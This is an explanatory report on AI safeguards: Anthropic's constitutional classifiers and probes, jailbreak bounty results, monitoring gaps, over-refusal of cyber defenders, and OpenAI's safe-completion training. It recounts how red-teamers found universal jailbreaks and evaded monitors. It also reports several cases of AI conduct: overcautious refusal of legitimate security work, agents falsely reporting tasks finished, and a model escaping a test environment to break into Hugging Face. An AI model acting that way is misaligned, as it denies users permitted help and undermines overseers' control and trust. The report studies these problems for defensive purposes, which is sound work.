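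A language model without safety training then writes thousands of requests on the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Programs translate the examples, reword them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless requests bought from contractors.

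This is quicker than collecting real requests for weapons, which are rare. It also lets Anthropic respond to a new kind of attack by changing the rules and generating new examples. But the examples are limited to requests a model can generate, and real users may phrase things differently, so the developer still has to measure the finished classifier on real traffic.

In the first version, Anthropic used the examples to train two classifiers, both of them language models. One read the request before Claude answered. The other read the answer as Claude wrote it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and estimated after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful:

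score after *t* tokens = probability that the whole answer is harmful, given its first *t* tokens

If the score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer there. Scoring only the complete answer would give the classifier more text to judge, but it would also make users wait.

A classifier that stops an answer partway through may stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 attacks by cutting each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

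### The prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours trying to break it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours".

The participants had to find one jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When the researchers required roughly the same detail as an unguarded model, the most successful participant got six answers, and only by combining several reports.

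But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A filter that refuses this often is much easier to defend, so the test is weak evidence of how well a usable version would have resisted attacks.

Sharma and colleagues used the result to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone following a long technical process. They assumed that a person succeeds at each step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. They also assumed that an attacker as good as their best participant gets detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial answers for the rest. The chance of success at each step is then:

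0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Someone using the guarded model has a 0.77ᴺ chance of completing *N* steps in a row, compared with 0.95ᴺ for someone using an unguarded model. For 20 steps, the chances are about 0.5% and 36%. The relative gap grows with every step, so even a filter that often fails could seriously hinder a long project.

The researchers call the model illustrative. It makes an important assumption in the classifiers' favor, that a failed step ends the project. In practice, a person could notice the mistake, ask more questions and try again.

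### The improved version and the public challenge

Anthropic then wrote a longer list of allowed subjects, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. It tested them on 10,000 computer-generated attacks about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

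The 0.38-point increase in refusals came from rules that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to wider rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would have run into the filter more often than someone asking for help with a cover letter.

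From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the challenge.

No entrant got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four did over the next two days, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it classed another attack as borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer.

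The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, when it could normally have patched a weakness or investigated an account that kept triggering them. Even so, a few days of public access produced a universal jailbreak, which two months of invited testing on the prototype had not. The public version was probably easier to break than the prototype because it refused far fewer requests.

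### Judging the answer with the conversation

The first version judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that showed only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced its two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request, then keeps checking the answer alongside the request while the model is writing.

The exchange classifier cut the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities by more than half. It cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model had to process every answer.

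To reduce computation, the researchers added a small classifier that reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. As with the staged checks on GPT-6 Astra, a mistaken flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The first system built this way sent about 10% of traffic on to the larger classifier and used less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Staging explains only part of this reduction, because the researchers also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient. The updated larger classifier by itself used about a third as much computation.

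### Linear probes

The small classifier still had to process all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which uses numbers that Claude has already computed.

As Claude processes each token, every layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

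score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + b

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Here the *a*s are the activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers give an example using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion calculations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

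Training a probe to work while Claude is still writing is difficult because each training label describes a whole answer. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, but only one goes on to forbidden material. That paragraph is then labelled "harmful" once and "harmless" once, so ordinary training would push the probe towards giving it a 50% probability of harm, even though it is safe.

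The researchers dealt with this by giving some tokens more influence than others during training:

weight of token *t* = e^(score at *t*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Tokens with high scores count most, so the probe receives little penalty for giving the safety paragraph a low score, as long as its score rises when the forbidden material appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer carries a heavy penalty, which suits a system in which one alarm can end the answer. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger the probe.

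A probe that read every layer let through roughly 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 stored attempts from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which makes it a poor choice as the only filter on chemists' questions.

In the final system the probe therefore screens everything but doesn't decide alone. When its score is high enough, the larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

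final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination beat either one alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. This is plausible but far from guaranteed. The pixel attacks on image models, described earlier, work by changing the numbers inside the model, and the stored attacks in this test came from people who weren't trying to fool a probe.

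### What the 2026 version costs and stops

Cunningham and colleagues compared the stages of their work, starting with their own rebuild of the first version. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
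|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The headline claim is a 40-fold cut in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the first version, compute fell by a factor of about 29. Anthropic says the new system needs roughly 1% as much compute as the model itself.

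Anthropic reports that the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original's, but this comparison uses the 0.38 points from 2025, which came from a different model, different rules and a different sample of traffic. In the table's like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refused more traffic than the two before it, so some of the improvement in computing costs and security came with extra refusals.

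A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Most people would seldom notice it, but the average doesn't show how often the system refuses a toxicologist or a microbiology student.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Against the rebuilt first version, they had found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours each.

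The final system's rate is based on only one vulnerability. If that system had been exactly as weak as the first version, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none, under the simplifying assumption that discoveries are independent. The final system is probably stronger than the first version, but there is too little data to distinguish it from the two in between. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half the questions partway through.

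Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that made the third system in the table answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The classifiers may also make successful attacks less useful. To get past them, attackers often have to disguise their requests, and the disguise can confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worries the researchers because it suggests that someone could design an attack that harms the answers less.

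### Who measured the results, and where the filters run

Almost all these figures come from Anthropic. Outsiders carried out most of the attacks and could earn money by succeeding, which makes the red-teaming more convincing than a company's usual tests of its own product. But Anthropic chose the questions, graded the answers with its own models and decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. Nobody outside the company has access to the traffic used to calculate the refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues thank government testers in Britain and the United States for attacking versions of the system, but don't report the testers' results separately.

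Anthropic itself has warned that such scores can mislead. In November 2026 it told other developers that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It also said that single-question tests can miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

A good test result also depends on the filter working properly. During red-teaming of the prototype, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

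A far bigger lapse became public in August 2026. For eleven months from May 2025, a setting meant for internal use had turned off the biological weapons classifiers on systems where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. The lapse affected about 133 million exchanges and a pool of around 50,000 contractors, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting turned off logging, so nobody could look up what the classifiers would have flagged.

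Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the affected conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of exchanges were potentially dual use. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

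### Harm spread over many requests

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can let through every step of a harmful project, but blocking every step that might belong to one would stop a lot of ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that the most sophisticated misuse it finds is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. In September 2026 it described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). A thief using a company's stolen credentials may also send requests that look just like an employee's, in which case only a change in behaviour over time would reveal the theft.

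In autumn 2026, Anthropic made public two ways of monitoring more than a single exchange. One covers a whole conversation, and the other covers weeks of a company's traffic.

### Claude's self-assessment

After answering, Claude now writes a short assessment, which the user doesn't see, of whether the conversation involves potentially harmful activity. According to Business Today, the assessment can include the reason for a flag, the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Anthropic has run the system on a large share of its traffic since June 2026, and every model since Claude Fable 5 supports it.

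Self-assessment flags conversations for later investigation but doesn't block anything, while the classifiers described above still run in real time. A mistaken flag therefore doesn't stop the user from getting an answer, though Anthropic may keep the conversation for longer and someone may examine it.

On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%. These figures come only from Anthropic. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed. The share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment finds could be much lower.

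Harmful conversations are so rare that a 1% false positive rate would flag far more harmless conversations than there are harmful ones. Reviewers would need the priority ratings, or a further automatic check, to find the serious cases. That rate would also make the system unusable as a filter that blocks answers. The final version of Constitutional Classifiers refuses about 0.05% of traffic.

Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when someone deliberately tries to evade it. One likely reason is that the same model writes both the answer and the assessment, so a jailbreak that affects one may affect the other. An assessment of one conversation also can't reveal a plan split across several accounts.

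### Records kept in the customer's cloud

A monitoring system can't spot a pattern that spans weeks without records from that period. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic analysed their prompts and Claude's answers and then discarded them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, Mythos and Fable.

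Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers on its advanced models.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that some regulated firms accepted the security argument for the retention policy but still could not use the models. They would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. The policy kept these legitimate users from the models even though it did not block any requests.

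Anthropic developed an alternative with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and announced it as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, eligible customers could have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the alternative was ready. Its public beta opened on 23 November.

Under the new system, the records still exist for 30 days, but they are encrypted in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer holds the keys. Automated software scans them from time to time for about 15 minutes. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. It can also detect when an AI agent goes beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

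When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team, which decides what to do. The Safety Case does not contain the prompts or answers. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't open the conversations that triggered it.

This suits a law firm that is not allowed to show privileged documents to outsiders, or a bank whose staff already have clearance to read sensitive material. It also leaves the customer to pay for the storage, which Anthropic expects to be a minor expense, and to find people to investigate the alerts.

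The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen password or an agent that does something the customer didn't intend. It is weaker when the people misusing the model control the account, because the detailed warning goes to them. Anthropic would know that something had triggered an alert but would not see the evidence when deciding whether to act.

Attackers could also spread their work over more than 30 days, since the older records would no longer be available for comparison. As of September, Anthropic had not disclosed how long a period its software examines at once, so the effective window may be shorter than 30 days. Neither Metz nor Help Net Security's report on the beta gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and a security team would need both to judge how many staff to assign.

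On Anthropic's own platform, the safeguards apply to requests sent through the main programming interface. They don't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with agents that Anthropic hosts, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The gap for hosted agents is notable because an agent working through a long task can take many harmless-looking steps without anyone reading them.

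## Legitimate requests refused, and GPT-5's training to answer in part

Security staff, like toxicologists and microbiologists, may be refused far more often than an average across all traffic suggests. To protect a network, they study malicious software, look for flaws an attacker could use and trace how an intruder got in, and they describe this work in much the same words as an attacker would.

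### Requests from student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender at an authorised event, so the researchers treat any refusal as a mistake. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them.

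The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. All three date from 2024, so the results are for an older generation of models.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
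| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Campbell's blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's definition also covers answers that sent the student to a professional and vague answers with no usable detail.

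A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases. The list includes "potentially malicious", so the program would count even a complete and useful analysis as a refusal if the analysis described a file that way. This may have inflated the figure for malware analysis in particular.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had labelled 50% of them as refusals, the humans labelled 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. That means 35 of the program's 100 refusal labels were wrong, and it missed five refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but the overall rate may not be one. The program flagged half of the checked answers but only 12.2% of the full set, so the checked answers weren't typical. If it also missed refusals in 5% of the unflagged answers in the full set, it missed about 105, which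 is about the same as the 102 or so answers it wrongly flagged. Five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but the true overall rate could be close to 12.2%.

### Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Campbell and colleagues call these words the dominant predictor of refusal, but their percentages imply that only about 5% of requests contained any of them, so nearly nine in ten refusals must have been of requests with none. Requests that contain the words may also ask for riskier help on average, so the words may not explain the whole difference in refusal rates.

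The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have responded more to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones than to particular words, although Campbell, in the blog post, mostly blames vocabulary.

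The models were more likely to refuse requests in which students said they were authorised, for example by mentioning the competition or their defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove such statements, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The paper describes no control in which the researchers sent the refused requests again unchanged.

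The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation. The published percentages imply only about ten such requests, so this result is weak evidence.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that claims of authorisation might backfire because a justification makes a request look more sensitive, or because models have learned from jailbreak attempts that attackers often pretend to be security researchers. According to Campbell, students who described an attack already causing damage got somewhat more help, but the benefit disappeared when they also used attack vocabulary or claimed to be authorised.

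The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. The study therefore shows that the models often failed to help, but not whether this lowered the teams' scores.

### Test sets for over-refusal

Researchers had measured over-refusal before. XSTest, from 2023, and OR-Bench, from 2024, consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. CyberSecEval 2 measured false refusals in cybersecurity, but with invented challenges. The competition requests are more realistic because students wrote them while professionals were attacking their systems.

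OpenAI uses its own test sets to measure over-refusal in its current models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling harmful requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, which means that Astra did better on at least one of these measures and no worse on the other. OpenAI also found that Astra added fewer excessive or judgmental warnings to its answers. But, as noted earlier, Astra refused slightly more harmless biology questions than Sol did, so biologists may not benefit from the overall improvement.

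These results don't establish how often current models refuse ordinary security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no figures. Some refusals are deliberate. OpenAI tested Astra on cyber red-teaming tasks (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Astra completed 7.4% of them under its default guardrails and 76.9% for users in the company's identity-checked access programme.

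### The argument over refused defenders

Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers. When a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps in the middle of an attack. Attackers can avoid the delay by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models often have fewer restrictions, and attackers can also remove their safety training.

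Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It could switch because running such models is its business, but many security teams have neither the equipment nor the experience to do the same. Bianco advises them to record how often their models refuse and to have an alternative ready.

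How far this supports looser guardrails depends partly on how capable the unrestricted models are. Guardrails mainly slow down defenders if the unrestricted models are as good as the best commercial ones, but they still keep the best tools from attackers if the unrestricted models are much worse. Bianco believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its guardrails can block legitimate defensive work. In the system card for GPT-5.6, it argues that broad access has safety benefits because the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI therefore aims its guardrails at large-scale malicious use and tries not to block everyday security work.

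The main argument for refusing is that a prompt can't prove who sent it. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) note that people often disguise malicious aims as security research or coursework. If a model gave more help to anyone who claimed to be authorised, attackers would make the same claim. That is a good reason to ignore such claims, but it doesn't justify refusing honest users more often because they mention their role.

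In his proposed remedy, Campbell largely accepts the point about proof. He wants authorisation to come from the system around the model instead of from text in the prompt, as with identity-checked access. The remaining disagreement is about people who haven't been through such a check, including students and staff who need help before an application can go through.

Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to cause more trouble when AI agents do the defensive work. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may skip the step and report that the work is finished. Developers also often begin an agent's instructions by stating what it is authorised to do, which might make refusals more likely. These concerns are reasonable, but the study didn't test them because it covered only single requests from people.

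### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it used safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the rules, even if that means answering only part of the question.

Yuan and colleagues compare two questions about igniting fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded like an engineering problem and the other slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. An attacker could therefore get the details by wording the question neutrally, and an honest user could be refused for phrasing it badly. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the neutral version, but explained why and suggested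 safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment.

To make this possible, OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required a refusal whenever a request came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not a procedure that someone could follow. The model should still refuse a user who says they intend to hurt someone, even if it would give the same general information to anyone else.

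To create training examples, OpenAI gives a model a request along with the relevant safety policy and records its reasoning and answer. Another model removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains GPT-5 on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. Depending on the request, GPT-5 may answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse with a short explanation and safer alternatives.

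The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Two reward models grade each answer, and the training system multiplies their scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a serious violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between. An answer can earn its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives.

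### An invented example: household cleaning products

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and how much gas the mixtures give off. The user may have found a cupboard of old bottles after moving house, or may want to hurt someone. The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
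| Lists products to keep apart, explains the danger and gives first aid advice | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Adds the amounts and conditions that produce the most gas | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The safety-focused answer is clearly better. It gives the person with the cupboard nearly everything they need, leaves out the details that would mainly help a poisoner, and doesn't depend on working out which of the two is asking.

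If a bare refusal had no value to the user, its reward would be 0, the same as for the worst possible violation, and the rule would give the model no reason to prefer refusing. The method therefore depends on rewarding explanations and alternatives, so that the model has a better option than a bare refusal or a dangerous answer.

The rule can also give a higher reward to an answer that breaks the policy slightly. Suppose a fourth answer includes a little more detail and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Its reward is 0.72, just above the 0.70 for the fully compliant answer. With helpfulness unchanged, the compliant answer would earn the higher reward only if the fourth answer's safety score were below about 0.78. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but the formula guarantees a reward of zero only when the safety score is zero. The model's caution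 in borderline cases depends on how harshly the safety grader scores them.

### Results against refusal-trained models

Yuan and colleagues compared two test models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. The second comparison is closer to what users experienced, but GPT-5 also had a newer design and different training data, so safety training alone doesn't explain its results.

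The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and an AI model graded four answers to each. GPT-5 Thinking gave a safe answer more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training also made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Overall safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same, but it fell slightly on those about illegal activity, though the researchers believe the extra failures were mostly less serious.

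Helpfulness was scored from 1 to 4, counting only safe answers. An outright refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative 3. In the controlled test, the score rose by more than one point on malicious prompts and only slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts. A large part of the gain on malicious prompts may therefore reflect more informative refusals. Answers of the kind OpenAI had trained the model to give also score higher on this scale, so an improvement was to be expected.

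As a check, three to five human reviewers compared two answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model had written each answer. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and judged for themselves what was safe.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Comparisons in which its answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
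| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. Reviewers clearly preferred the safe-completion models on average, but in nearly a third of cases they found the refusal-trained model more helpful. They also judged about one answer in ten from the newer models to be unsafe, although the prompts were much riskier than ordinary traffic.

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the human review, the share of answers with the worst safety rating fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Severity matters as much as the overall failure rate, because a vague answer that breaks the rules may be of little use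 to an attacker.

### What partial answers can miss

A partial answer gives an attacker something to build on. Yuan and colleagues describe jailbreaks that start with a general discussion and gradually push the model towards usable details. Safe-completion training bases its reward on a single answer, so it shares the weakness of filters that check one exchange at a time. An answer can correctly receive the top safety score and still supply the last detail an attacker needs.

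In its biological threat assessment for Astra, OpenAI argues, much as Anthropic does, that an attacker would need help with many steps, and that each further question gives the company another chance to refuse or ban the account. The argument is more convincing for laboratory work than for software, where an attacker can test each attempt within seconds. For self-harm and violence, OpenAI also uses a system that combines warning signs from several conversations, which the model alone could not do.

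Honest users face a different problem, since they may not notice what the model has left out. If an analyst asks where malware could be hiding and gets an incomplete list, they may check every place on it and conclude that the computer is clean. After a refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere. GPT-5 disclosed what it withheld in the fireworks example, and OpenAI rewards such transparency in training, but only as one part of a single helpfulness score. The paper does not test whether users notice missing information.

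The studies also differ in what they count as help. Campbell and colleagues count general guidance without usable details as a refusal, while the same answer could score 3 out of 4 on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's scale makes more sense for the person with the cleaning cupboard. But for a defender who needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable, a partial answer may be no better than a refusal, because the test program either works or doesn't. Safe-completion training can therefore raise OpenAI's helpfulness scores without solving much of the problem in the student study.

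*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more limited change. The model still refuses the same requests, but it adds an explanation and suggests safer alternatives. This makes the refusal clearer to users, but doesn't help those whose legitimate requests the model wrongly refuses.

### Safe completion in OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI used safe-completion training in every GPT-5 model, and the idea has since become more prominent in its safety documents. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) listed its main content tests under "Disallowed Content". The corresponding section of Astra's September card is called "Safe Completions" and covers the model's actions as well as its written answers.

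The main measure in that section is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. Despite the name, it doesn't measure how much of the request the model completed, so it means little without OpenAI's separate tests for over-refusal.

GPT-5.5 Thinking gave safe responses to 92.6% of dual-use biology questions, GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.1% and Astra to 97.0%. The card does not report how much useful information Astra's safe answers contained.

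OpenAI has also made refusals depend partly on the user again, by giving Astra a stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help the model normally gives. If OpenAI wrongly rates a security analyst's account as high risk, the model may refuse to answer a question from the analyst that it would answer for someone else.

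## Claude Fable 5: one model released with two sets of guardrails

OpenAI's account ratings can make the same model answer two people differently. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic openly set different guardrails for different users by releasing one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has extra guardrails. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it.

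### The release of 9 June 2026

Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public since April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend important software, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published about a week before Fable 5, argued that a general release would need guardrails that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing guardrails were sufficient.

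Anthropic had wanted guardrails that were both strong and precise. The ones it released were strong largely because they blocked whole subjects, including harmless questions. The company said it would narrow them later.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic includes distillation because someone could release the resulting model without guardrails. When a classifier flags a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user gets a notice. This is called a fallback.

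According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, companies that build their own products on Fable 5 have to arrange for another model to try refused requests themselves. The programming interface returns a refusal and reports which classifier caused it. Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that Fable 5 refuses before writing anything.

Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 and costs the same. Glasswing partners got it with the cybersecurity guardrails lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists a version with the biology and chemistry guardrails lifted but the cybersecurity ones still in place.

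To test the classifiers, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on hacking tasks with the fallback turned off, and reported that the model made no progress on any of them. The tests did not try to evade the classifiers, so they show how broadly the guardrails cover hacking but not how well they withstand attack. According to Anthropic, outside red-teamers found no universal jailbreak before the launch, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

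### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure doesn't show how fallbacks were distributed among users. If 40 sessions in 1,000 involved one, the rate would be 4% whether those sessions came from 40 people who each had one question diverted and hardly noticed, or from two security analysts who each used Claude 20 times and had a fallback every time.

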